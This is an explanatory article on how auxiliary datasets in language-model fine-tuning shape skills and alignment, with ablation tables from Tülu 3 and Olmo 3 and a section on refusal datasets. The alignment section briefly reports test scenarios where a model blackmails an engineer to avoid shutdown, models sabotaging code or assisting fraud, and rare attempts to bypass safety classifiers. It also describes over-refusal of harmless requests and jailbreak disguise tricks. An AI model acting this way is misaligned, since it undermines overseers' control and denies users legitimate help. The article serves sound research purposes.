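# Auxiliary Datasets in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Language Models and Their Effect on Alignment

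## What is an auxiliary dataset in supervised fine-tuning?

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Developers first train the model on a very large body of text. Later, in supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they train it on a much smaller collection of prompts, each paired with the response they want. The core of this collection is general instruction data, such as requests to summarize an article or draft an email. An auxiliary dataset is one that developers add to this core for a particular skill or behaviour, such as worked mathematics problems, code, conversations with real users, or examples of declining a harmful request. The mixture is the full set of datasets in one training run, together with their proportions.

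An auxiliary dataset can change a model's behaviour well outside the skill its makers meant it to teach. The choice of training mixture therefore matters for test scores and for alignment, which is roughly the effort to make a model act as people intend.

### The stages of training

In pretraining, developers adjust the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) so that it gives a higher probability to each next token in a broad collection of text, much of it from the internet. The result is a base model, which continues a prompt but doesn't necessarily answer it. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) gave OpenAI's base model GPT-3 the prompt "How can I steal from a grocery store without getting caught?" It continued with more questions, including one about getting away with murder. Those questions are a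 reasonable guess at what might come next on a web page.

For SFT, a developer would pair the same prompt with a response, such as a short reply that declines to help with theft and offers to look for local food banks. The model then learns to predict the tokens of that reply.

Preference training uses two responses to the same prompt, one better than the other. The better response might be the reply about food banks, and the worse one a long lecture on why stealing is wrong. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method, raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one, measuring both probabilities against those of a frozen copy of the model from the start of the training stage.

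In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, a scorer gives each one a reward, and training makes highly rewarded responses more likely. The scorer may be a reward model, a separate model trained to predict which response people would prefer, or a program that checks mathematical answers. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), an open recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, uses SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with checkable answers. Some developers also add a midtraining stage before any fine-tuning. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) uses this stage to train the model on synthetic documents about its intended values.

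The stages use very different amounts of data. For OLMo 2, another open model from the Allen Institute, *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) lists 22.4 terabytes of pretraining text, 939,000 SFT examples, 378,000 DPO examples and 29,900 reinforcement learning examples.

The later data is small, but it has a considerable effect on how the model behaves. InstructGPT, the finished model from Ouyang and colleagues, answered the theft question with practical tips. They had chosen the prompt to show this behavior, which they attributed to training data that prioritized helping the user.

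### How a mixture becomes a loss

SFT lowers a loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts the responses. For a mixture of $K$ datasets it has the form

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\,\mathcal{L}_k(\theta),\qquad \mathcal{L}_k(\theta)=\frac{1}{N_k}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_k}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}-\log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t}).$$

Here $D_k$ is the $k$-th dataset, $N_k$ is the number of response tokens in it, and the weights $w_k$ sum to 1. Each example has a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ of $|y|$ tokens, where $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ is the sequence of response tokens before it. The model has parameters $\theta$ and assigns probability $\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})$ to the correct token, given the prompt and the preceding response tokens. A token contributes about 0.69 if the model gave it probability 0.5, and about 4.6 if the model gave it probability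 0.01. The inner sum includes only response tokens, so the model conditions on the prompt but is not trained to predict it.

Training moves $\theta$ in small steps that lower $\mathcal{L}$, so $w_k$ sets how strongly dataset $k$ influences those steps. Often nobody chooses $w_k$ directly. The standard loss, which *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) sets out, weights every response token equally, so $w_k$ is the dataset's share of all response tokens.

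When the loss averages over all response tokens, an auxiliary dataset's share of the weight can be far from its share of the examples. For example, in a mixture of 90 mathematics solutions of 1,000 tokens each and 10 refusals of 50 tokens each, refusals are 10% of the examples but only 500 of the 90,500 response tokens, about 0.55%. If the loss instead averages within each example and then across examples, the refusals get 10% of the weight, and each refusal token counts twenty times as much as each solution token.

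Developers can switch between the two weightings without meaning to. Lambert and colleagues noticed that models trained with their own code scored worse than models trained in other set-ups, and traced most of the gap to the way a widely used software library averaged the loss. Suppose a batch holds two examples with $n_1$ and $n_2$ response tokens and summed losses $l_1$ and $l_2$. Processed together, they give

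$$\frac{l_1+l_2}{n_1+n_2},$$

which weights tokens equally. Processed one at a time to save memory and averaged afterwards, they give

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{l_1}{n_1}+\frac{l_2}{n_2}\right),$$

which weights examples equally. A setting that ought to have affected only memory use had changed the effective mixture. The team moved to a summed loss, which treats all tokens alike, and reported generally better performance on its early mixtures.

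The opposite choice, weighting examples equally, can also work better. *OvisOCR3 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that reads text from documents, trained on about 8.8 million examples from five domains. Each domain had 16–23% of the examples, but long responses still dominated the token count. Of two versions of the model, the one that weighted examples equally did better on tasks with short responses. Refusals are usually short too, so they might also benefit, but neither comparison reported separate results for them.

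A developer can make a dataset count for more by raising either its proportion in the mixture or its weight in the loss. Raising the proportion makes the model see the dataset more often, and with a fixed data budget it also means lowering another dataset's proportion. Changing the weight, as *DomainPilot* (2026) points out, changes an example's contribution without changing what the model sees. A published ratio may also differ from the ratio of tokens that count in the loss. *Beyond Data Schedule* (2026), a study of pretraining, found that mathematics made up only 43.58% of these tokens in a nominal one-to-one mixture, because the training code excluded some tokens.

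Even a dataset's share of tokens is only a rough guide to its influence. Tokens that the model already predicts with near certainty, such as much of a long algebraic derivation, produce almost no change in the parameters. The opening words of a refusal may produce a large change, because a model inclined to comply may assign them very low probability. Some newer methods deliberately alter this balance. For example, Dynamic Fine-Tuning, which *PriFT* (2026) uses as a baseline, multiplies each token's loss by the probability the model gave that token, which reduces the contribution of surprising text.

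### Kinds of auxiliary dataset

The most familiar kind of auxiliary dataset trains the model in a skill. It contains mathematics problems with worked solutions, programming tasks, questions about tables or scientific papers, or examples of calling an external tool.

Real user chats come from logs of people talking to an assistant, usually from WildChat, a large public collection. These chats include requests that dataset designers would not have thought to write.

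Refusal data consists of requests that the assistant should not fulfil, paired with responses that decline them. It is often combined with similar but harmless requests, paired with helpful responses, so that the model does not learn to decline those too.

Only 240 of the 939,344 examples in the mixture cover facts about the model itself. Lambert and colleagues wrote 24 prompts and responses by hand and used each pair ten times. They also filtered out responses from other sources that contained information about models or their developers. Without that step, a model trained on text from GPT-4o could easily learn to name OpenAI as its maker.

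Datasets about values and character are meant to teach a disposition that carries over to situations the data doesn't cover. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) worked on training Anthropic's Claude models with both examples of good conduct and the reasons for it.

Replay mixes data similar to that used in an earlier training stage into a later one so that the model keeps what it learned. This data may be pretraining text, ordinary instructions or, when someone fine-tunes a finished assistant on a new task, safety examples.

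### Prompts, responses and the teacher model

The prompt and response in an SFT example often come from different sources. Many of the prompts in *Tülu 3* came from public datasets. Lambert and colleagues generally kept responses written by humans or leading models, and had GPT-4o write new ones where the response was missing or came from a weaker model. For their Python data, GPT-4o wrote the problems and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the programs. A model that writes responses for training another model is called a teacher model.

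A dataset's name is not enough to tell what a model will learn from it, because the same questions can be paired with responses from different models. *Olmo 3* (2025), for example, kept the questions in an existing mixture but replaced the responses from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with new ones from GPT-4.1.

An experiment can vary only the teacher, the model that writes the responses. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) used mixtures of 10,000 examples, by default half safety prompts and half general ones, with two versions of each mixture. The model under study wrote the responses in one version, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote them in the other under the same instructions. Any difference between models trained on the two versions must therefore come from the responses.

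### What "alignment" means here

Ouyang and colleagues defined an aligned model as one that acts in accordance with the user's intentions, which they took to mean being helpful, honest and harmless. They acknowledged relying on the judgement of about 40 contractors, who followed instructions written by the researchers and agreed with one another about 73% of the time. They also found honesty and harmlessness hard to measure. Honesty requires comparing what a model states with what it believes, and nobody could observe its beliefs, so they measured whether its statements were true. They dropped a general rating of "potentially harmful" because it required too much speculation about how people would use an output, and asked instead about narrower things such as violent content.

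Later work has used narrower measures, four of which matter most for fine-tuning data. Harmful compliance is the share of harmful requests that a model fulfils. Over-refusal is the share of harmless requests that it declines. A harmful compliance score means little without an over-refusal score, because a model that refused everything would look perfect. In Anthropic's coding tests related to cybersecurity, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also declined more legitimate ones.

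Truthfulness means avoiding both inventing facts and repeating common misconceptions. On tasks where the answer should use only information in the prompt, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

The last measure is agentic misconduct, which is misconduct by a model that acts through tools instead of only replying. Researchers usually test for it in invented scenarios, such as one in which a model can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes newer cases in which models sabotaged code or assisted fraud. A model that behaves well in chat may still misbehave as an agent. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, the alignment data for Claude 4 was mostly chat without tool use. When the company ran a scaled-down version of that training on a smaller model, the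 rate of agentic misconduct fell only slightly and then levelled off.

Such scenarios are designed to provoke the behaviour, so the rates they produce don't measure how often it occurs in ordinary use. When Anthropic monitored its internal use of Claude Opus 5, it found attempts to bypass safety classifiers or network restrictions, or to gain illegitimate access to a service, in fewer than 0.01% of completions.

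### InstructGPT and the alignment tax

The worry that alignment data might damage other abilities is as old as the standard recipe. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with demonstrations, trained a reward model on human rankings, and then applied reinforcement learning. People preferred the outputs of the resulting model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. But scores fell on several public benchmarks, and the team called this loss an "alignment tax". In the notation of *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026), the tax is

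$$\Delta_{\text{tax}}=\Phi(\theta_{\text{pre}})-\Phi(\theta_{\text{safe}}),$$

where $\Phi$ is the score on a general test, $\theta_{\text{pre}}$ the pretrained model and $\theta_{\text{safe}}$ the same model after alignment training.

For the largest InstructGPT model, with a few worked examples in the prompt, the alignment tax was a drop of 17.8 points on the reading test SQuADv2 (from 69.75 to 51.95) and 7.5 points on DROP, a test of reasoning over paragraphs (from 35.27 to 27.78). OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) argues that developers are less likely to adopt alignment if it makes models worse at tasks people care about.

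The remedy was replay. During reinforcement learning the team maximized

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi^{\text{RL}}(y\mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}\right]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\left[\log \pi^{\text{RL}}(z)\right].$$

In the first term, $r$ is the reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\beta$ sets the penalty on the new model $\pi^{\text{RL}}$ for drifting from the SFT model $\pi^{\text{SFT}}$. The second term, weighted by $\gamma = 27.8$, rewards the new model for predicting pretraining text $z$. The added text was a small fraction of GPT-3's training corpus, as OpenAI said, but the run used eight pretraining examples for every reinforcement learning episode. OpenAI had also mixed 10% pretraining data into the SFT run that produced the starting model.

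With replay, the SQuADv2 score recovered fully, to 69.93, and the DROP score mostly, to 33.34. A stronger penalty on drift did not have the same effect. In tests on the smallest model, the performance losses remained even with $\beta$ at a hundred times its usual value, so the old data itself seems to have mattered. Replay did not restore performance on DROP without worked examples in the prompt, where GPT-3 scored 27.53, a model with SFT alone 15.79, and the final model with replay 15.23.

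The same problem occurs in SFT today. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) fine-tuned the open model Qwen3-32B to be less self-interested, using 9,963 responses in which Claude Opus applied a philosophy of impermanence. Misconduct in invented agent scenarios fell from above 40% to under 3%. Accuracy on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, also fell, from 70% to 48%, partly because the model often failed to give a final answer. They then mixed in 2,956 generic instructions that Qwen3-32B had answered itself, about 23% of the new mixture. GPQA accuracy recovered to 68.7%, and misconduct stayed low, at 4%.

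GPQA accuracy depended on which model wrote the training answers. It was 38.9% after training on Claude Sonnet's answers to the same 2,956 prompts, compared with 71.7% in the matching run on Qwen's own answers, though there was only one training run for each teacher. In related experiments on a smaller Qwen model, a larger Qwen teacher did much less damage than GPT-4.1 or Claude Sonnet 5. Ranking the teachers by damage gave the same order as ranking them by how improbable their text was under the student model, which is the quantity that the SFT loss measures. The damage may be narrower than the GPQA figures suggest, because in one of the experiments on the smaller model, scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, showed no clear difference between training on another model's text and training on the student's own.

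## What does each dataset in a published mixture contribute?

A developer can measure what a dataset contributes by retraining the model without it and comparing the two versions. Each of these ablations requires another training run, and many developers don't publish theirs. Lambert and colleagues published ablations for the Tülu 3 mixture of November 2024. Newer models have long outscored Tülu 3, but developers of open models still reuse its datasets.

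### The contents of Tülu 3

| Category | Examples | Share | Main sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 334,252 | 35.6% | Persona problems (219,940), NuminaMath, OpenMathInstruct 2 |
| Code | 142,275 | 15.1% | Evol CodeAlpaca, persona Python problems |
| General chat | 116,872 | 12.4% | WildChat (100,000), No Robots, OpenAssistant |
| Safety and non-compliance | 110,983 | 11.8% | WildJailbreak, WildGuardMix, CoCoNot |
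| Knowledge recall | 104,982 | 11.2% | FLAN v2, SciRIFF, TableGPT |
| Multilingual | 100,000 | 10.6% | Aya |
| Precise instruction following | 29,980 | 3.2% | Persona instructions |

People wrote some of the prompts, and programs generated others. WildChat's prompts came from real users, OpenAssistant's from volunteers, and No Robots' from expert annotators. FLAN v2 compiles older language-processing tasks. The mixture leaves out ShareGPT, a popular collection of chats, because the users who shared those chats never agreed to let them be used for training.

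Where public data ran short, the team generated prompts from personas, which are one-line descriptions of people, such as a machine learning researcher who works on neural networks. The team gave GPT-4o a persona and asked it to write a matching prompt, such as a mathematics problem. It used about 250,000 personas because a model that writes thousands of problems from one fixed request tends to repeat itself. The five persona datasets hold 284,919 examples, 30% of the mixture.

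OpenAI's models wrote a large share of the responses. GPT-4o answered the persona prompts in mathematics and instruction following and rewrote the responses in WildGuardMix. The WildChat examples are conversations with GPT-4. These datasets alone contain about 400,000 examples, 43% of the total.

The table measures datasets by number of examples, but the team's loss weighted them by number of response tokens. Mathematics probably made up a larger share of the tokens than of the examples, and refusals a smaller share.

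### Removing one group of data at a time

The team retrained Meta's Llama 3.1 8B base model four times, leaving out a different group of data each time. It scored each model on twelve tests, seven of which appear below. The safety score is itself an average over six tests. IFEval checks whether a response follows instructions that a program can verify, such as "your answer should contain exactly 3 paragraphs". GSM8K contains grade-school word problems, MATH contains harder competition problems, and HumanEval+ tests short Python programs. AlpacaEval uses a judge model to compare each response with one from a reference model. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

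| Training data | Average of 12 | Safety | IFEval | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval+ | AlpacaEval | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full mixture | 60.1 | 93.1 | 72.8 | 76.2 | 31.5 | 81.4 | 12.4 | 46.8 |
| Without safety data | 58.0 | 74.7 | 71.0 | 76.9 | 32.6 | 79.6 | 12.4 | 45.5 |
| Without persona data | 58.6 | 93.9 | 53.6 | 76.8 | 30.1 | 79.0 | 13.5 | 48.9 |
| Without mathematics data | 58.2 | 93.5 | 70.6 | 64.1 | 23.5 | 80.5 | 12.0 | 47.1 |
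| Without WildChat | 58.9 | 95.2 | 70.1 | 75.8 | 31.8 | 80.7 | 7.5 | 45.2 |

The specialized data mostly affected the tests it was meant for. Without the mathematics data, the twelve scores fell by a combined 22.2 points, and GSM8K and MATH accounted for 20.1 of those points. Without the persona data, IFEval fell by 19.2 points, while the combined total of the other eleven scores rose slightly.

WildChat had a broader effect. Removing it lowered ten of the twelve scores, and AlpacaEval accounts for only a third of the net loss. Scores on a reading test, a set of reasoning puzzles and IFEval each dropped by 2 to 3 points. Real users ask for many different things, so a sample of their requests probably includes something relevant to almost any test.

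The instruction-following data had a large effect for its size. The persona ablation removed five datasets at once, but the 29,980 persona instructions are the likely cause of the fall in the IFEval score, because leaving out the mathematics data lowered that score by only 2.2 points. However, the team wrote the persona instructions to cover the 25 types of constraint that IFEval uses, so the model was trained on the test's format. Results from the institute's next family of models, *Olmo 3*, suggest that this training transfers poorly. After SFT, the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model scored 81.7 on IFEval but 27.4 on IFBench, a test of constraints that the developers had held out during development. IFBench may be harder, but that alone probably doesn't explain a gap of 54 points.

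An ablation measures what a dataset adds to everything else in the mixture, so useful data can appear to contribute nothing. In Lambert and colleagues' table, the GSM8K score rose from 76.2 to 76.8 when the persona data was removed, although their text says it dropped. The roughly 220,000 persona mathematics problems seem to have added nothing on that test. The other 114,000 mathematics examples were apparently enough, since removing all the mathematics data lowered the score by 12 points. If the team had removed those 114,000 examples instead, the persona problems might have looked essential.

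How much the data helps also depends on the base model. Training Qwen 2.5 7B on the same mixture raised its MATH score from 31.5 to 49.4, a gain of 17.9 points. That is more than twice what the whole mathematics collection contributed on Llama.

### Is safety data independent of the rest?

Lambert and colleagues called their safety data "generally orthogonal" to the other datasets, meaning that removing it left the model's other skills roughly unchanged. If that is true of every mixture, a developer can add safety data without an alignment tax (a loss of other skills).

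Most of the damage from removing safety data was indeed to safety. The average fell by about 2.1 points. The safety score is one of twelve in that average, so its own drop accounts for

$$\frac{93.1-74.7}{12}\approx 1.5$$

of those points. The other eleven tests together account for the remaining 0.5.

That small remainder was spread unevenly across the tests. Scores fell by 1.7 to 1.9 points on both versions of HumanEval, on IFEval and on the reading test DROP, while MATH rose by 1.1. In total, the eleven other tests lost 6.2 points. Removing the mathematics data lowered the total for the ten tests outside mathematics by 2.1 points, so by this measure the mathematics data was the one of the two datasets with less effect outside its own subject. Random variation could explain part of the difference. Five runs of the full mixture with different random seeds had average scores between 59.8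 and 60.1. The team used the best run as its reference, which makes every ablation look slightly more harmful than it was.

The claim is therefore a fair approximation for this mixture when safety data is removed. Removing it did not make the model noticeably better at anything except perhaps mathematics, so there is little sign that including it weakened other abilities. But the experiment only compared using all of the safety data with using none, so it can't show what would happen if a developer doubled the amount.

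The safety score also depends on data that seems unrelated to safety. It rose from 93.1 to 95.2 when WildChat was removed, perhaps because WildChat's conversations, in which an assistant mostly does what the user asks, make a model more willing to comply in general. The team did not test this explanation, and part of the two-point rise may be noise. The safety data's larger share of the mixture is a less likely explanation. Removing WildChat's 100,000 examples raised that share from 11.8% to 13.2%. Removing the mathematics data would have raised it to about 18%, but safety rose by only 0.4 points in that run.

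The model trained without dedicated safety data still scored 74.7, higher than the 70.7 of a model trained on the previous mixture, Tülu 2. Some caution must therefore come from the base model or from refusals in the other datasets.

Training on larger fractions of the mixture improved the average score, and especially GSM8K, but lowered truthfulness as measured by TruthfulQA. An average over twelve tests easily hides such a loss. Tülu 3 also scored below Tülu 2 on TruthfulQA at both sizes, 46.8 against 49.4 at 8 billion parameters and 55.7 against 57.8 at 70 billion. Removing the persona data raised the score by 2.1 points, so those synthetic problems may be partly responsible.

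### Earlier evidence that skills compete

In *How Far Can Camels Go?*, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained models on twelve instruction datasets and found that different datasets improved different skills, and that no single dataset or combination did best on every test. Some of the same researchers later worked on Tülu 3, and the earlier study led them to add data for particular skills.

*How Abilities in Large Language Models are Affected by Supervised Fine-tuning Data Composition* (Dong et al., 2023) varied the amounts of mathematics, code and general chat data. Scores in mathematics and code kept rising with more data, while general ability levelled off after about a thousand examples. Mixing the three kinds improved scores when there was little of each, but could lower them when there was plenty. The amount of each kind mattered more than the ratio between them.

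Tülu 3 shows little of the conflict that Dong and colleagues found when data was plentiful. Removing a third of a million mathematics examples slightly lowered scores on HumanEval+ (code) and AlpacaEval (chat). Those scores should have risen if mathematics had been crowding out code or chat. The successor to Tülu 3 shows clearer signs of competition, because its developers added datasets to a small mixture instead of removing them from a large one.

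### Olmo 3 and the Dolci mixtures

*Olmo 3*, published in December 2025, describes Think models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and Instruct models, which answer directly. Their SFT mixtures are Dolci Think SFT, with 2,268,468 examples (for the 7-billion-parameter model), and Dolci Instruct SFT, with 2,152,112. The table compares each category's share of examples in these mixtures and in Tülu 3.

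| Category | Tülu 3 | Dolci Think SFT | Dolci Instruct SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat and identity | 12.4% | 4.0% | 14.4% |
| Precise instruction following | 3.2% | 15.8% | 6.4% |
| Mathematics | 35.6% | 37.8% | 12.5% |
| Code | 15.1% | 29.5% | 15.3% |
| Science | 1.1% | 4.4% | 4.8% |
| Safety | 11.8% | 4.0% | 5.1% |
| Multilingual | 10.6% | 4.3% | 4.6% |
| Logic puzzles and verifiable reasoning | none | none | 21.9% |
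| Tool use | none | none | 10.6% |
| Older language tasks and tables | 10.1% | 0.2% | 4.4% |

Tülu 3 and Dolci Instruct SFT each contain about 110,000 safety examples, but the safety share is less than half as large in Dolci because the rest of the mixture grew.

The team needed responses with visible reasoning for the Think mixture. QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team, wrote most of the responses in mathematics, code and instruction following, and DeepSeek R1 wrote those for chat and safety. Many prompts appear repeatedly with different responses. The largest mathematics dataset has 752,997 examples, but each problem occurs up to sixteen times, which implies roughly 47,000 different problems.

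The team filtered these responses heavily. It ran programs against test cases and kept only the instruction-following responses that a checker approved. It also removed mentions of other developers, as the Tülu 3 team had done, and reasoning that reflected Chinese political values.

The Instruct mixture adds about 228,000 examples of tool use. Most come from a synthetic set in which language models played the user, the assistant and the tools. This set covers 42,600 functions, but only 24% of its conversations need several tool calls for one request. Agents with access to real search tools produced the rest. Their examples cover only a handful of functions but often need longer sequences of calls, as 76% of the web-search examples do. The team combined the two to get both variety and difficulty.

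After SFT alone, the Think model scored much lower on safety than the Instruct model, with 65.8 against 89.5 at 7 billion parameters and 64.8 against 92.1 at 32 billion. Their safety prompts came from the same three datasets, so the prompts can't explain the gap. The responses might, because DeepSeek R1 wrote them for the Think model, and the models DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs scored only 54.0 and 63.6 on the same safety suite. There are other possible explanations. Long reasoning in the mathematics and code data also reduces the safety data's share of tokens, and a model that reasons at length may respond differently to a dangerous request.

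The order of training also affected the results. The team started SFT for the Instruct model from the finished Think SFT model instead of the base model. In a test on an intermediate version, this raised the average over ten benchmarks from 44.5 to 47.8, with gains of 5.6 points on MATH and 3.7 on IFEval. The resulting model kept some of the Think model's skill but gave short answers with no trace of its reasoning style.

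### What happens when a dataset is added

To choose the Instruct mixture, the team started with a general base mixture of 100,000 examples and added up to 100,000 more from one category at a time. It trained an older OLMo 2 model on each combination.

| Added to the base mixture | Average of 8 | IFEval | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval+ | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 29.0 | 61.7 | 30.1 | 6.6 | 23.2 | 5.8 |
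| WildChat | 30.9 | 59.7 | 32.2 | 6.9 | 23.2 | 19.2 |
| Instruction following | 30.7 | 74.1 | 42.2 | 7.9 | 14.6 | 5.5 |
| Older language tasks | 30.3 | 60.3 | 34.7 | 6.6 | 21.3 | 5.8 |
| Science | 29.4 | 57.3 | 34.9 | 8.3 | 20.7 | 6.8 |
| Mathematics | 29.3 | 54.0 | 39.7 | 14.2 | 18.3 | 5.4 |
| Multilingual | 29.1 | 60.3 | 31.4 | 6.9 | 21.3 | 4.9 |
| Code | 28.7 | 57.3 | 28.2 | 6.9 | 26.8 | 5.8 |
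| Safety | 27.0 | 56.0 | 28.2 | 6.5 | 14.0 | 6.8 |

As in Tülu 3, each specialized dataset raised the score on the test it targeted, but here the losses on other tests are easy to see. Every addition except the instruction-following data lowered the IFEval score, and mathematics lowered it most, by 7.7 points. The instruction-following data lowered the HumanEval+ score by more than a third.

Some datasets helped on unexpected benchmarks. Instruction-following data raised the GSM8K score by 12.1 points, compared with 9.6 points from mathematics data. The MATH score barely changed in the same run, so the model had probably not become much better at mathematics. It may have learned to finish a solution and state the answer in the form the test requires.

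Adding safety data produced the lowest average. HumanEval+ fell from 23.2 to 14.0 and IFEval from 61.7 to 56.0, whereas in the Tülu 3 ablation, removing safety data lowered both scores. The share of safety data is a plausible reason for the difference. Safety examples made up 12% of Tülu 3, but adding up to 100,000 of them to a mixture of 100,000 could bring their share to about half. With so many refusals and cautious replies, relatively little of the training data would involve writing programs to a specification.

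The drop may be due to chance. HumanEval+ has only 164 problems, and the number solved fell from 38 to 23, a difference of about twice the standard error expected from the number of problems alone. With eight additions and eight tests, a few large swings should appear by chance. The comparison also has no safety score, so it doesn't show whether the safety data made the model safer.

A similar set of experiments for the Think model began with 100,000 reasoning examples, mostly in mathematics, code and science. This base mixture had little conversation, and adding almost any conversational data helped. AlpacaEval rose from 19.0 to 38.5 with real chats, to 33.0 with safety data and to 30.2 with multilingual data. In the Instruct experiments, where the base mixture already included general instructions, safety data had raised AlpacaEval by only one point and multilingual data had lowered it.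 Both sets of experiments added the same categories of data, so the different results must be due mainly to what the models were already learning from the rest of the mixture.

Training on very good responses can harm a model that has already learned from better-suited ones. The developers took a finished Think SFT model that averaged 70.3 on ten tests and continued SFT on responses from Qwen3 32B, which itself averaged 83.2. The model's average fell to 64.5, and it scored lower on all ten tests. They suggest that these responses were weaker than the data the model had already seen. Another possible explanation is that the responses were improbable under the model being trained. De la Fuente and Conmy found that such improbability tracked damage in their experiments.

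### A mathematics-heavy mixture against a conversational one

A developer can also compare whole mixtures. In *Fixing It in Post*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) trained the same two base models separately on Tülu 3 and SmolTalk, with the same settings. SmolTalk is a mixture of about 1.1 million examples that Hugging Face built for small conversational models.

A judge model, Llama 3.3 70B, labelled nearly every example in Tülu 3 and SmolTalk. In Tülu 3, 95% of the conversations have a single exchange, whereas 70% of those in SmolTalk have several. Editing, creative writing, brainstorming and advice make up about 10% of Tülu 3 and about 30% of SmolTalk. Mathematics makes up 36% of Tülu 3 and 23% of SmolTalk.

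These differences had surprisingly little effect on most skills. Among models fine-tuned from Llama 3.1 8B, the Tülu 3 model scored 74.4 on GSM8K and 74.1 on IFEval, while the SmolTalk model scored 74.8 and 74.5. The Tülu 3 model did better on the Python test HumanEval (58.5 to 54.5), and the SmolTalk model had a slightly higher average across fourteen tests (51.4 to 50.3).

TruthfulQA was the main exception. The base model scored 45.2, the Tülu 3 model 46.4 and the SmolTalk model 55.7. The comparison also helps explain the fall that Lambert and colleagues had noticed. The Llama model's score fell from 50.8 with a sample of about 100,000 Tülu 3 examples to 46.4 with the full mixture, but with SmolTalk it rose from 53.8 to 55.7. More SFT data therefore doesn't always reduce truthfulness, and something in the Tülu 3 data seems to cause the fall. The effect also depends on the model. On SmolLM2,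 which has 1.7 billion parameters, both full mixtures scored about 44, above the base model's 36.6, and neither score fell as the mixture grew.

Djuhera and colleagues then combined the best-rated examples from both sources. Their first mixture, about 80,000 examples selected only for quality, cut the share of information-seeking questions to 12%, from 25% in Tülu 3 and 20% in SmolTalk. The Llama model trained on it did worse on HumanEval and IFEval than when trained on either source. Selecting by quality labels had removed whole kinds of request along with bad examples, so they added back 3,000 examples from categories that had become rare. This raised HumanEval from 48.8 to 51.2, but IFEval fell slightly further.

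The final mixture, TuluTalk, has 808,000 examples, 14% fewer than Tülu 3. It averaged 51.6 on Llama, only 0.2 points above SmolTalk, so the reduction in data is better established than the gain in quality. None of the fourteen tests measured refusals or harmful compliance, so Tülu 3's 110,983 safety examples could barely raise its average. A developer who chose a mixture by these averages would have no reason to keep those examples.

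### Open recipes in 2026

Later developers have often built on these mixtures. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) describes a fully open model from the chip maker AMD. Its SFT data is Dolci Think SFT plus 300,000 mathematics examples, 161,000 competitive-programming examples and 197,000 science examples. None of the additions concerns safety, so the safety share falls again, to roughly 3%. The safety prompts are largely the ones Tülu 3 used in 2024.

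NVIDIA built the safety data for *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) around an explicit choice among response types, and discarded any response that a content-moderation classifier flagged as unsafe. It also removed very short translation examples, which had lowered performance in an earlier version.

For the last phase of SFT, Liu and colleagues selected 512,000 examples based on the mistakes their model made in mathematics and code. The average score on eleven tests was 74.4, compared with 72.9 for a random selection of the same size. The largest gain was on IFEval, from 76.7 to 81.5, although the selection did not target instruction following. One of the automatically written search queries for code data may explain this gain, because it specified problems with strict output formats, including exact word counts and capitalization rules, and IFEval checks similar constraints. None of the eleven tests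 covered safety, so any effect on refusals was not measured.

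## What do refusal datasets teach, and what do they cost?

The safety data in Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 comes from CoCoNot, WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix. All three datasets include both harmful requests and harmless ones that sound dangerous.

### CoCoNot, WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix

CoCoNot, the dataset from *The Art of Saying No* by Brahman, Kumar and colleagues (2024), includes unsafe requests as well as requests that are incomplete (a question with a false premise, for example), unsupported (asking a text model to watch a video), indeterminate (a question nobody can answer) or humanizing (asking the assistant what it had for breakfast). An assistant shouldn't simply comply with any of these, but correcting the user or asking a question is often better than a flat refusal. Tülu 3 uses 10,983 CoCoNot examples, and its developers found that contrastive prompts like those in CoCoNot helped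 prevent over-refusal.

*WildTeaming at Scale* (Jiang, Rao and colleagues, 2024) introduced WildJailbreak, a dataset of about 262,000 examples in four parts. For one part, GPT-4 wrote 50,050 direct harmful requests across 13 risk categories, and GPT-3.5 wrote detailed refusals. For another, GPT-4 wrote 50,050 harmless requests that share vocabulary or a sensitive subject with harmful ones, such as how to eliminate the risk of bacteria in raw sushi, and GPT-3.5 answered them.

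The other half of WildJailbreak consists of disguised requests. The team searched chat logs and collected about 105,000 instances of tricks that real users had tried on chatbots, such as hiding a request in a joke. Language models then rewrote each direct request using two to seven of these tricks. This produced 82,728 disguised harmful requests, paired with the refusals from the direct versions, and 78,706 disguised harmless requests, paired with ordinary answers.

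WildGuardMix began as training data for a classifier. In *WildGuard*, Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) wanted a tool that could judge whether a prompt is harmful, whether a response is harmful, and whether a response is a refusal. The last two judgments differ because a harmless response can still be a mistaken refusal, as when someone asks how to kill a Python process and the assistant refuses to discuss violence.

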